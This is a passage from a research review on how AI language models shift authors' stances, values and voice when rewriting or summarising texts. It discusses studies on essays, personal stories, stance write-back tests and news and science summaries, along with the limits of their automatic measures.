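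In another example, a student supported self-driving cars but listed four objections and granted that both sides made valid points. When asked for a general revision, GPT-5 mini replaced the objections with a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs regulation, and called further deployment "the responsible course". The revised essay still supports self-driving cars, but it omits the student's admission that the other side made valid points, much as the clerk's summary omitted the woman's admission about efficiency.

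Abdulhai and colleagues write that the models frequently changed conclusions and that the edited essays converged on support for self-driving cars. They give examples but don't count how many conclusions changed. Their measurements show that the essays shifted in the same direction, and the examples suggest that the shift was toward supporting the cars.

### Personal stories

Most of these models were small or cheap, and the leading systems might do better. *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro between 1 and 15 March 2026. Each model rewrote 300 first-person stories, averaging 244 words, from sources that included oral-history transcripts, written recollections and Reddit posts. For each story, the model was asked once to improve it while preserving its meaning, once to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone,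 and once simply to rewrite it.

The study measured 13 features of style, such as word length, contractions and the share of first-person pronouns. It reports each change as an effect size, d, which is the average change divided by a measure of how much the texts vary. By convention, a d of 0.8 is large. When asked to improve the stories, all three models moved each of the 13 features in the same direction. The average effect size was 0.60 for GPT-5.4, 1.29 for Claude and 1.45 for Gemini. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. Contractions fell by 31%. First-person pronouns fell by 9%, much less than in the student essays.

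Simply asking for a rewrite produced changes about as large as asking to "improve" the text, so the word "improve" did not cause them. Asking to preserve the author's voice made the changes about a third smaller.

Most of this concerns style, which can change without altering the values a person expresses. Five further measures come closer to what the writers were trying to express. Among these, phrases of hindsight such as "looking back" became more common (d = 0.49), as did abstract nouns (0.58), while words such as "because" and "therefore" became rarer (−0.47). The narrators of the rewritten stories sound as if they had already come to terms with events, and they give fewer explicit reasons. If the woman had written that she would pay more tax *because* her mother taught at the school, a rewrite might keep both facts but lose the connection.

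One published example shows a change in values that simple measures would miss. The narrator contacted a stranger on an online server who had changed their name to "disgusting trash", because "I genuinely love to keep everyone around me happy, including strangers". Claude, told to preserve the author's voice, turned this into a "deep, almost instinctive need to see the people around me doing okay". The narrator wants to help strangers in both versions, so a test of stance would find no change. But the rewrite turns something the narrator loves doing into something closer to a compulsion, so a reader would form a different idea of why this person is kind.

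### Style or meaning

All three studies used only automatic measures. No human readers compared the originals with the rewrites to judge what each author thought. Models change style a great deal, so a measure that is sensitive to style could register a change of opinion when only the wording had changed.

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested their score on human writing, and it identified the correct side for 86.6% of Twitter posts and 90.1% of arguments. A score built from arguments about abortion classified 84.4% of Twitter posts on abortion correctly, and one built from the posts classified 83.2% of the arguments correctly, so the score doesn't depend entirely on one format. They also told Gemma 3 12B that it held political views, which they varied in steps from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. As the instruction became more liberal, the bias towards Clinton grew and the bias towards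 Trump shrank. As it became more conservative, the bias towards abortion weakened and then reversed.

These checks show that the score responds to opinion, but it could also respond to style. Suppose that in 2016 supporters of feminism on Twitter tended to write in fuller and more cheerful sentences than its critics. Then an edit that made a critic's post fuller and more cheerful would raise its score even if the criticism was unchanged. The accuracy figures can't rule this out because they are all for human-written texts. To do so, researchers would need people to label a sample of the rewritten posts by stance, and then check the scores against those labels.

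Some of the reversals in the table may therefore be scoring errors. The score misclassified about 18% of human posts on feminism, and 18.8% of Luna's rewrites of critical posts on feminism counted as reversals. If the score's errors fell mainly on critical posts, they could explain much of Luna's figure. They are unlikely to explain Gemma's 60.8% unless the score is far less accurate on Gemma's prose than on human prose. In the published reversals, the change of view is clear from the text.

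The published examples of strengthened opinions are less clear. One, from the atheism collection, is a joke by someone who keeps being asked about becoming a vicar and is "scared it might actually happen". The larger Gemma model made the writer "half-convinced it's my destiny" and added a request for prayers. The score moved from 0.231 to 0.061, further "against atheism". The rewrite moved the writer's attitude from alarm towards acceptance, but the writer takes no position on atheism in either version. The score fell because the rewrite sounds more like the posts of religious people.

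Embeddings of whole texts are a bigger problem, because two of the studies used the same embedding model, MiniLM-L6-v2, and drew opposite conclusions. Abdulhai and colleagues found that AI-edited essays moved further from the originals than the students' own revisions did, and concluded that the meaning had changed. Van Nuenen found that the personal stories and their rewrites had an average similarity of 0.84 to 0.90, depending on the model, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. He concluded that the models had changed the stories' form but largely kept their content.

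Both sets of numbers can be right because they come from different comparisons. A rewritten story is much more like its original than like a stranger's story about something else, but an edited essay can still differ from its original more than the author's second draft does. Neither comparison measures whether a reader would still infer the author's view from the new version. The random pairs are a very weak standard, because any two versions of a story about one break-up will share the break-up. The students' drafts are a better standard, but a large difference from them could come from formal nouns and missing pronouns as well as from new opinions.

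The story study also found that rewrites that changed the style more tended to have lower embedding similarity to the original (r = −0.26). Van Nuenen takes this as a sign that heavier rewriting preserves slightly less meaning, but we would see the same correlation if the embedding responded partly to style. Abdulhai and colleagues repeated their analysis with a second embedding model and got the same pattern. This rules out a quirk of MiniLM, but not the possibility that both models mix style with content.

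Embedding distance can also miss a reversal of meaning, which is just as serious an error. Claude's sentence about drawbacks and benefits shares its subject and much of its vocabulary with the student's, so the two probably have similar embeddings, even though one denies what the other asserts. Claude had the shortest arrows of the three models in general revisions, and grammar edits without comments moved essays little. Yet the clearest reversal in the published essay examples is a grammar edit by Claude. If the council chose its editing tool by embedding distance, it might well pick one that usually makes small changes but occasionally reverses a writer's claim, for example by deleting a "not".

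Together, the measures are good evidence that models move many authors' texts in a common direction. The published pairs show that some of this movement is a change of view, but there is no reliable estimate of how much of it is. It's also unclear how a human editor would compare, because the students revised their own work, knowing what they had meant, and none of the studies gave the same texts and instructions to a second person.

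### Why the changes share a direction

To test whether models insert their own opinions into other people's texts, Tsirtsis and colleagues asked the models to write a statement about each topic, beginning with "I believe that", and scored the answers. Across combinations of model and topic, the opinion in a model's statement had a moderate correlation of 0.41 with the bias the model introduced, which means that one accounts for about 17% of the variation in the other. The combinations cover only six topics and five models that behaved alike, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests.

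In the experiment with political instructions, the researchers changed the model's leaning, and its edits shifted to match. A leaning can therefore affect edits even when the model is instructed to preserve meaning. The experiment doesn't show that the usual bias comes from a leaning the model already has.

The results on atheism are the main difficulty for this explanation. The models spoke favourably of atheism when asked directly, but they tended to push posts away from it. Gemma 3 12B turned an atheist's post saying that Jesus "wasn't real" into one about how Jesus's story "continues to inspire and challenge us today". Someone who had only asked the models for their opinions would have predicted the wrong direction.

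Gemma's results for politicians don't fit a partisan leaning either, since it moved posts towards both Clinton and Trump. A tendency to make posts warm and affirming would explain this better. A model with that tendency would soften attacks on a politician of either party, turn mockery of religion into inspiration, and have trouble with an argument for executing people. When a Twitter user asked whether the country was so desperate as to consider "a 60+ woman as president", Qwen3 32B produced a tribute to experience and resilience. This explanation is an interpretation of the published results, and no one has tested it directly. The student essays are also a difficulty for it, because the models' general revisions increased positive words by 37 to 54% but also increased negative words by 24 to 38%.

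van Nuenen proposes something broader, a default register towards which models draw whatever they rewrite. The best evidence is that the rewritten stories became more alike. Claude reduced the variation between texts on 78% of 58 measures of style. When the study tried to match each rewrite to its original by style alone, it succeeded for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites but only 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, where guessing would have managed 0.3%.

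Another piece of evidence for the default register, the change in contractions, is weaker than it looks. The paper reports that contractions fell in oral-history transcripts and rose slightly in more formal recollections, as if the models were moving both towards the same level. But its breakdown for GPT-5.4 shows contractions also rising in Reddit posts, which had the most to begin with. A pull towards a common level would have lowered the number in Reddit posts.

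The idea that models have a default register fits the data on style well, but it doesn't explain why they have one or how it affects opinions. It helps explain changes in stance only if the register conveys attitudes, as the uplifting tone of the rewritten posts seems to. The models might also misread people. One Twitter user wrote that ice was cracking in summer, "SO ALARMING", and added the hashtag #climatechangehoax. Ministral 3 8B took the sarcasm literally and wrote a sincere warning about Arctic ice. Such misreadings can happen without any bias in the model, but they will still shift texts in one direction if people on one side of an issue are sarcastic more often.

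The remaining explanation is training on human ratings. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that if developers train a model to please raters in general, without teaching it what each user wants to say, it will learn to write prose that most people find convincing. They compare the result to clickbait. This could explain why the edited essays became both more emotional and more analytical, and why models from competing companies behave alike. But the companies also train on much the same internet text, which could also explain the similarity. None of the three studies tested the effect of training on human ratings by giving the same texts to one model before and after it.

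## Tests of whether a stance survives being written out and read back by AI

In the paraphrasing tests, researchers had to estimate from the wording alone how strong a view each text expressed before and after the rewrite. In *Stance Drift*, Liu and colleagues choose the starting stance themselves, so they need to estimate only the final one. One call to a model writes the chosen stance out, and another reads it back.

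The researchers took 114 topics, such as "Casinos should be banned", from a collection of debate speeches, set two aside and used the other 112 as propositions. In the first call, the model received a proposition, five answer options and a letter indicating one of them. It had to write an argument of at most 100 words that fit this option without mentioning it. In the second call, the model received the proposition, the argument and the same five options.

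The researchers ran 100 trials for each stance on each proposition, or 56,000 arguments per model. They tested eight models between 21 January and 12 February 2026, and GPT-5.4 on 10 March.

This test resembles the case of the neighbour who turns a few words into a post that the clerk's system then reads, except that the model starts from a letter of the alphabet, while the neighbour's words at least mention the bus or the taxes.

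### The transition matrix

For each proposition, the results fill a five-by-five table, the transition matrix. The entry T(i, j) is the probability that the second call chooses stance j when the first call wrote for stance i, so each row adds up to 1. If every stance survived, the diagonal would contain only ones. Liu and colleagues sort all the other entries into five patterns of error:

| Starting stance | Read as "agree strongly" | Read as "agree" | Read as "neutral" | Read as "disagree" | Read as "disagree strongly" |
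|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | Preserved | Moderation | Moderation to neutral | Flipping | Flipping |
| Agree | Polarisation | Preserved | Moderation to neutral | Flipping | Flipping |
| Neutral | Deviation from neutrality | Deviation from neutrality | Preserved | Deviation from neutrality | Deviation from neutrality |
| Disagree | Flipping | Flipping | Moderation to neutral | Preserved | Polarisation |
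| Disagree strongly | Flipping | Flipping | Moderation to neutral | Moderation | Preserved |

The stance preservation rate is the average of the diagonal entries over all five stances and all 112 propositions. Random guessing would score 0.2.

### What came back

No model exceeded 0.7 with the standard prompts, and the best change tested raised GPT-5.4 only to 0.775. The table gives each pattern's share of all trials. The last column adds the preservation, polarisation and moderation rates to give the share of stances that came back on their original side, counting neutral as a side.

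| Model | Preserved | Polarisation | Moderation | Moderation to neutral | Flipping | Deviation from neutrality | Right side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | .686 | .244 | .024 | .001 | .005 | .040 | .954 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .683 | .191 | .014 | .015 | .069 | .030 | .888 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | .673 | .122 | .057 | .005 | .078 | .065 | .852 |
| GPT-5.4 | .593 | .328 | .002 | .000 | .018 | .059 | .923 |
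| GPT-4o mini | .570 | .246 | .022 | .009 | .097 | .057 | .838 |
| Qwen3 A3B | .545 | .216 | .065 | .001 | .052 | .120 | .826 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | .519 | .165 | .041 | .082 | .178 | .016 | .725 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .514 | .174 | .085 | .012 | .103 | .112 | .773 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .438 | .158 | .087 | .000 | .180 | .137 | .683 |

Polarisation was the largest error for seven of the nine models. For the other two, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemma 3n, it was flipping, which is much worse for the author. GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model in the test, almost always kept the author's side but usually got the strength of a moderate view wrong.

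Stances were imperfectly preserved across nearly all the topics tested. GPT-5.4's results were statistically compatible with perfect preservation on only about 3 of the 112 propositions for "agree" and about 2 for "disagree".

The order of the options doesn't explain it either, though it has a small effect. When the researchers reversed the options for GPT-4o mini, its overall rate rose only from .570 to .584. But the rate for "agree strongly" fell from .933 to .830 and the rate for "disagree strongly" rose from .784 to .907, so the model seems to favour whichever extreme is listed first.

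### A rate that depends on who is speaking

GPT-5.4's rate of .593 is an average of five very different numbers. From "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", they are:

(.996 + .147 + .703 + .136 + .982) / 5 = .593

The average gives each stance the same weight, as if equally many people held each one. On plenty of issues, most people hold moderate views. Suppose that 10% of a public agree strongly, 30% agree, 20% are neutral, 30% disagree and 10% disagree strongly. These weights are invented, but with them the rate becomes:

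.1 × .996 + .3 × .147 + .2 × .703 + .3 × .136 + .1 × .982 ≈ .42

So GPT-5.4 would misreport the stances of more than half of this public. The weights also change which model does best. Llama 4 Maverick's rate barely changes, at .67, because it preserves moderate stances about as well as other stances, while GPT-4.1 drops from .69 to .58. A council that chose by the published rate would pick GPT-4.1, even though it does worse than Llama 4 Maverick for these people.

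In the invented public, 20% hold a strong view. After GPT-5.4 wrote out and read back everyone's stance, at least 69% would appear to hold one, because it turned 78% of "agree" into "agree strongly" and 86% of "disagree" into "disagree strongly". Supporters and opponents move apart by similar amounts, so the shift favours neither side and the average opinion might hardly change. But the councillors would see a village split into two strongly opposed camps, when most people had only a mild preference.

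### Whether the errors arise in writing or in reading

To separate errors in writing from errors in reading, Liu and colleagues took 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments on the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned", 20 for each of five stances. Nine people read all 100 without AI help and labelled each with one of the five stances.

The researchers treated the majority label from human readers as the stance the argument conveyed. They counted a writing error when that label differed from the stance the model had started with. They also counted a reading error, sometimes for the same argument, when the label differed from GPT-5.4's own reading (its most common answer in nine attempts).

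| Starting stance (20 arguments each) | Errors in writing | Errors in reading |
|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 0 | 0 |
| Agree | 20 | 19 |
| Neutral | 5 | 13 |
| Disagree | 0 | 20 |
| Disagree strongly | 1 | 1 |

All 20 arguments written for "agree" argued against abandoning AI, so the stance was already reversed before the arguments were read back. The "disagree" arguments kept their stance when written, and people recognised every one as moderate opposition, but GPT-5.4 read them as strong opposition. The neutral stance was distorted in both the writing and the reading calls.

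Individual people agreed with the majority label 74.3% of the time, and GPT-5.4 agreed with it 47.2% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours people because each person's own vote counted towards the majority, although one vote in nine probably can't explain a gap this large. People also read a hundred arguments on the same question and could compare fierce ones with mild ones, while the model saw each argument by itself. Nobody has tested whether GPT-5.4 would do better if it could compare them too.

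### Can a hundred words show how strongly someone agrees?

One could object that the test asks for something impossible. The model has 100 words, is not allowed to name the option, and isn't told how "agree" differs from "agree strongly". A person who mildly favours a fuel tax and a person who strongly favours it may well give the same three reasons. If their arguments come out alike, a low preservation rate would show only that the scale makes finer distinctions than the text can convey.

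Liu and colleagues reply that if strength were simply hard to read, models should weaken strong views about as often as they strengthen moderate ones. Instead, polarisation exceeded moderation for all nine models. For GPT-5.4, the figures were .328 and .002.

This reply rules out a reader who is unsure and guesses evenly, but not one who can't see any difference and always picks the stronger label. The second kind of reader would get every "agree strongly" right and every "agree" wrong, which is close to what GPT-5.4 did.

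Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) faced a similar problem in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, where they had 19 models turn a number into a probability word such as "likely" and then turn the word back into a number. A model that uses only a few distinct values can't avoid some error, so they built baselines to separate this error from real inconsistency between the two directions. Most models were consistent, and a few did no better than chance.

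*Stance Drift* has no such baseline for strength, but its published rates allow a rough check. If the arguments for "agree" and "agree strongly" were indistinguishable, the reader would choose each label at the same rate for both sets, and the two success rates would add up to at most 1. For GPT-5.4 they add up to 1.14, and the two rates on the "disagree" side add up to 1.12, so it recovered little information about strength from its own arguments. But the "agree" pair adds up to 1.56 for GPT-4.1 and 1.53 for Llama 4 Maverick. These two models put a good deal of information about strength into 100 words and recovered it, so the task is possible.

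The human readers' majority labels matched the starting stance for all 20 "disagree" arguments and for 19 of the 20 "disagree strongly" arguments. So GPT-5.4 had expressed the difference between the two stances when writing, but missed it when reading. The human labels can't show whether the same happened with "agree", because none of the 20 moderate arguments agreed with the proposition.

It also helps to tell readers what a moderate view looks like. *IssueBench* (2025), a test of political bias in AI writing, used five labels defined by something visible in the text. For example, a "mostly pro" text favours one side but briefly mentions the other, while an "only pro" text doesn't mention the other side at all. Two people who labelled 500 AI-written texts disagreed on just 14, so people could judge strength reliably once they had a criterion for it. The best AI reader, Llama 3.1 70B, scored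 0.77 out of 1 on a measure that counts every label equally. Most of its mistakes were about strength, confusing "only" with "mostly", and merging those labels raised the score to 0.88.

*IssueBench* gives another reason to suspect the reading step. When its researchers told GPT-4o mini in November 2024 to write about an issue as something good, the model consistently added drawbacks on 77 of 212 issues without being asked to. If models tend to write this cautiously, much of the polarisation in *Stance Drift* may come from the second call, which reads the text back. However, the two studies used different prompts, and no one has checked this across the 112 propositions.

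The human check covered only one proposition, and an unusual one. GPT-5.4 reversed all 20 of the "agree" arguments that people read, but only 7.6% of its "agree" stances across all 112 propositions. The check therefore shows that a short argument can convey strength and that GPT-5.4 can fail to detect it. It doesn't show how many of the errors on fuel tax or casinos arise in writing and how many in reading.

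### Where AI readers agree with people

Other studies find that AI systems read stances about as well as people do. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three people and three AI judges rated the same 200 texts. The human consensus correlated at .85 with the median AI rating, and 95% of the ratings were within one point of each other. In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), four graduate students labelled 40 statements as opposing, neutral or supporting. All four agreed on only 37.5% of the statements. In 94% of comparisons, the AI label was at least as close to the consensus of three students as the fourth student's label was.

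These results seem to conflict with GPT-5.4's .472 because they come from more forgiving measures. A reader who turns every "disagree" into "disagree strongly" is still within one point, ranks the texts in nearly the right order, and makes no mistakes on a three-point scale. An AI reader can therefore match people closely on these measures while making mild opponents sound like strong ones. A council that wants to know how much residents care would need a test that scores strength of opinion separately.

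AI models have trouble with neutral texts even when they can choose among three labels (support, opposition and neutral). *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on human writing. GPT-5.6 labelled 78.5% of 3,006 English texts correctly and 74.7% of 2,584 Chinese conversations. Of its roughly 655 errors on the conversations, only 35 confused support with opposition, and nearly all the rest involved the neutral label. Claude Sonnet 5 made about 710 errors, of which 101 confused support with opposition. Both models also did worse when the target was a full claim, like the propositions in *Stance Drift*, than when it was a noun phrase. For *PolitiSky24* (2025), a collection of political posts from the social network Bluesky, an AI reader correctly identified 91.4% of opposing stances, 75.7% of supporting ones and 66.8% of those that were neither.

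"Neutral" means different things in these tests. In *Stance Drift* it means a balanced argument, while Li and colleagues also use it for texts unrelated to the target. In both cases, the reader must avoid attributing a side to the text.

People also have trouble with this, at least when inferring what an author thinks. In *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021) compared readers' labels for tweets with survey answers about Donald Trump, lockdowns, masks and vaccines from the 1,129 people who had posted them. The readers almost never labelled an author neutral when that author had given neutral survey answers. This was partly because many people answered the survey while undecided and tweeted after making up their minds. Even so, the majority judgement of human readers is a good standard for what a text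 conveys but a weaker one for what its author believes.

### Why a stance comes back reversed

Stance flipping was rare for the strongest models, but it does the most damage when it happens. After looking through the arguments, Liu and colleagues suggest that models mishandle negation and mistake cautious support for opposition, and that propositions containing words like "ban" are especially prone to reversal. They did not test these observations.

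Tests on other tasks make the first suggestion plausible. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37 to 71% of cases, such as answering "Madrid" when asked what is *not* the capital of Spain. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), open-source models disagreed 80% of the time with statements that people should *not* do something, such as rob a store, while commercial models did much better. Flipping in *Stance Drift* also varied widely between models, from .005 for GPT-4.1 to .180 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

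However, negation doesn't easily explain the 20 reversed arguments about abandoning AI. GPT-5.4 wrote all 20 "agree strongly" arguments on the same proposition correctly, so it could understand the proposition and argue for it. A general reluctance to criticise AI should have affected those arguments too.

A likelier explanation is that the model made its agreement milder by adding qualifications. One of the reversed arguments begins, "AI should not be abandoned, but its use should be approached carefully." There are no degrees of abandoning something, so a writer who softens the case for it soon ends up arguing for keeping it under supervision. Similarly, if a villager reluctantly concluded that the school should close and asked a model to put this gently, the model might write that the school should stay open for now, with a careful review of its costs.

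## Tests of summarising

Unlike a paraphrase, a summary has to leave something out, and the omission can change the value that readers infer even if every remaining sentence is accurate.

### How an accurate summary changes a value

Suppose another of the letters to the council, from a man in the same village, reads:

> My own children left the school years ago, but I would rather pay more tax than see it shut. The council promised the families who built it that it would stay open, and closing it would be a betrayal. The head teacher tells me the roof will last another ten years. But I would accept closure if fewer than fifteen children enrol next autumn.

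A system summarising this has to choose which points to keep. "Resident would pay more tax to keep the village school" leaves out his condition, so he seems to oppose closure unconditionally. "Resident would accept closure if fewer than fifteen children enrol" omits his reasons and makes him seem easy to persuade. Both summaries are accurate, but a councillor tallying responses might count the first as against closure and the second as for it.

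The system also shortens the points it keeps. The man's first sentence weighed the school against his money, but the summary, "Wants school to stay open", mentions only the school. It is a fair summary, but a neighbour who would like the school to stay open as long as it costs him nothing would get the same one.

Short summaries also tend to be general. "Has concerns about how closure would affect the founding families" isn't a false description of a man who accused the council of breaking its word. But "concerns" could also describe a minor practical worry, so a reader can't tell from the summary that he was making a grave moral charge.

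Attributions are easy to cut because they take up space without adding a new point. If a summary includes the claim that a school's roof will last another ten years but omits its source, the claim may well be true, but readers won't know that it came from a head teacher who wants to keep her school open. Value judgements can lose their source in the same way. If the council's own digest includes "Closing the school would betray the families who built it" without attribution, readers may take it for the council's opinion.

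Finally, a summary can add a frame, an angle from which to understand the facts. Every detail could be true in "As the council looks for savings, a resident has asked it to spare the village school", but this line presents the man as asking for an exemption from cuts, when he wrote about a promise.

### Values in GPT-3's summaries

The earliest study of values in AI summaries found much cruder failures. In 2021, Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3 summarise laws, speeches and philosophy. They published a preprint, *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*, in 2022 and a journal article, *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, in 2026. Johnson writes in her doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine* (2026), that after the preprint she re-examined the raw data and completely rewrote the article for the journal.

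The researchers used Davinci, the most powerful version of GPT-3 at the time, which OpenAI had not yet trained much to follow instructions. They had ties to ten countries and chose texts from their own cultures that expressed values at odds with mainstream American ones. To get a summary, they added either "TL;DR" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") or "Summarize for a second grader" to the text. They ran each English text six times and texts in other languages more often, then discussed as a group whether each output had kept the original value.

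| Source text | Value in the source | Outputs that kept it | An output that didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian firearms law | Public safety comes before gun ownership | 4 of 6 | Warned of "the end of the right to self-defense" |
| Simone de Beauvoir, *The Second Sex* | Criticism of men who want women to resist and then submit | 3 of 9 | "Women are attracted to men who are dangerous" |
| Angela Merkel's 2015 speech on refugees | A constitutional duty towards people who have fled | 6 of 20 | Called for limits on immigration |
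| French government text on state secularism | Secularism unites the country | 1 of 12 | Tied secularism to "the rise of Islamism" |
| UN convention on women's rights | Women and men have an equal right to decide how many children to have | 7 of 8 | Called the UN's opinions on women "all bad" |

The counts are rough. The Merkel row, for example, is based on 6 faithful outputs, 10 changed ones and 5 irrelevant or nonsensical ones, which add up to 21, although there were only 20 runs.

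Johnson and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 often shifted the texts towards American values because so much of its training data came from the United States. The firearms output fits this explanation well, since it contains a call for Australians to contact their representatives and have them vote against the bill. In the World Values Survey, 28.3% of Americans said they had carried a weapon for security, compared with 4.7% of Australians.

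But the study has no comparison group of texts that express mainstream American values, so we can't tell whether GPT-3 was shifting texts towards American values or distorting whatever it received. The one American text, a speech by Malcolm X, was also badly distorted. The "TL;DR" in the prompt may have contributed too. The phrase is common in online forums, so a model that had mainly learned to continue text may have produced what a forum user would write next, which is often a hostile opinion.

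The researchers also judged that GPT-3 kept the values in documents from the UN and its agency UNESCO, and they suggest that texts negotiated between many countries are less likely to be changed. They seem to have judged these outputs leniently. The seven outputs they counted as faithful to the women's convention apparently include "The right to an abortion is a human right", although the excerpt doesn't mention abortion. The UNESCO excerpt requires those who build and use AI to reduce its environmental impact, but one output was "AI is a powerful tool for tackling climate change", which praises AI and leaves out the duty.

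The study shows that a model can reverse a value expressed in a text when asked only to summarise it. It can't show how often this happens, because the researchers picked texts likely to cause trouble and ran each a few times, on a model that OpenAI kept updating. Many of the outputs were plainly inaccurate, so a reader with the original would have caught the errors.

### Whether a summary keeps an article's political stance

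In *P³SUM*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) measured how often summaries change the political stance of news articles. They drew 500 articles at random from two news collections and had six systems summarise them, including ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and four older programs built for summarising. A classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories, labelled each article and summary as left, centre or right by American standards.

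Depending on the system, 38 to 45% of summaries kept the article's label, and about a quarter of all summaries shifted to a partisan extreme.

The human-written reference summaries in two standard datasets were no better. The classifier found a changed label in 57% of those for CNN and Daily Mail articles and in about 61% of those for BBC articles. Developers use such summaries to train and grade summarising systems, so the systems may have learned some of the changes from people.

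However, these figures depend on the classifier, and some of its labels seem wrong. One summary it labelled right-leaning said that Joe Biden must confront the pandemic, rebuild the economy and address climate change. In another, the EU's foreign policy chief urged governments to do more for refugees. If the labels of articles and summaries were unrelated, and the classifier used all three labels equally often, they would still match a third of the time. The actual match rate of 38 to 45% is close to that, so much of the apparent change is probably noise, perhaps because a few sentences are too short to classify reliably.

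A better example is the summary that one system, T5, wrote of a centrist article about Biden's election. The article described how different groups had voted and what would limit him in office. T5 kept only the limits (a Republican Senate, a conservative Supreme Court and hostility from Trump supporters), in almost the article's own words. The classifier labelled this summary left-leaning. People might disagree about the label, but they would get a different impression from the summary than from the whole article.

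The researchers also built a system, P³SUM, which starts from random noise and refines the whole summary over 1,000 steps. At each step, it uses the classifier to move the draft's political label towards the article's. P³SUM preserved the label in about 54 to 55% of cases on three datasets, clearly more often than the alternatives on one and slightly more often on the other two. The same classifier steered the system and graded the results, so some of the gain may come from fitting the classifier without representing the author any better. People who checked summaries of 150 articles judged that 59% had kept the stance. This is close to the classifier's figure, but the people and the classifier may have disagreed about which summaries kept it.

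Later tests differ on the direction of the change. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that summaries were often more neutral than the original articles. On immigration, 36% of right-leaning articles and 16% of left-leaning ones became neutral when summarised, while 10% of neutral articles moved left and 2% moved right. Readers who want balanced news might welcome this, but an opinion writer would not want their argument made neutral.

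*When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) found something close to the opposite when models summarised several articles together. The researchers supplied equal numbers of left, centre and right-leaning articles, but every family of models underrepresented centrist views. Right-leaning content made up about 50 to 56% of the output of Llama 3 models, compared with a third in a balanced summary. The slant also changed with model size, as small Qwen2.5 models leaned left and the largest leaned centre-right. So a system's political slant on one summarising task doesn't reliably predict its slant on another.

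### Whether a summary adds a frame

A summary can keep an article's political side and still present the events from a new angle. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) measured how often this kind of framing appears in 15,499 summaries of BBC articles. The summaries came from two collections published in 2024 and were written by 27 systems, ranging from small, early programs to GPT-4 and versions of Claude and LLaMA.

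In one example, the human summariser wrote that, according to a study, shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. An AI system wrote instead that the country had been "hit by a growing scandal". This wording adds a judgement about how serious the matter is and leaves out the study, so the claim appears without a source.

Three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) voted on whether each summary was framed, meaning it presented the story through a recognisable interpretation. Framing could come from loaded words, from blaming someone, or from emphasising some facts and omitting others. An expert in framing analysis also labelled 320 of the summaries, consulting a second expert in doubtful cases. Agreement between the expert labels and the models' votes was 0.616, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

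The researchers then corrected for the jury's errors. Of the summaries that the jury had called framed, experts agreed on 77.8%. Of those it had called not framed, experts thought that 16.3% were framed after all. If the jury flags a share *p* of a system's summaries, the corrected framing rate is therefore

0.778*p* + 0.163(1 − *p*) = 0.163 + 0.615*p*

For example, a system with half its summaries flagged gets a corrected rate of about 47%. The correction also narrows the differences between systems, because no corrected rate can fall below 16.3% or rise above 77.8%.

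People often framed stories too, in about 53% of their summaries of political news and 31% of those on health and science. Nearly all of the most capable models exceeded the human rate on politics, and many also did on health and science. Smaller models often fell below the human rates, but Pastorino and Moosavi think this is partly because their summaries were too poor to convey any interpretation. Systems with extra training on BBC articles and their human summaries framed significantly less than the same systems without it, so a one-sentence summary doesn't have to be heavily framed.

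The comparison with people is less reliable because the experts labelled 320 summaries, all of them machine-written. The correction is therefore valid only if the jury makes the same errors on human prose. If the jury misses more of the framing in the BBC's house style, the human rates are too low. The experts also labelled an average of only about twelve summaries per system, too few to check whether the jury treats GPT-4's writing differently from a small program's.

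The label also describes only the summary, so if a BBC article already presented the meat sales as a scandal, a faithful summary would count as framed and a bland one would not. The rates therefore measure how often these summaries contain an interpretation, not whether it came from the article or the summariser. Finding that out would require comparing each summary with its article. Systems that framed more often than the people who summarised the same articles probably did add some framing of their own.

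### Dropped qualifications and broader claims

The best evidence on dropped qualifications comes from science, where authors limit their claims carefully and researchers can check whether summaries keep those limits. A scientific finding is a belief rather than a value, but a summary can drop "among patients in this trial" just as it can drop "if fewer than fifteen children enrol".

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the originals. They tested older models from early 2024 and newer ones in March 2025. They called a conclusion generalised if it did at least one of three things:

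- It described a whole category without saying how many of its members it meant, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It put a result in the present tense, so that what happened in one study became something that happens in general.
- It recommended an action.

The table shows how often conclusions were generalised in 100 medical abstracts and in the models' summaries of them. The right-hand column shows the results when the prompt also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

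| Text | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
| Claude 2 | 19% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% | |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

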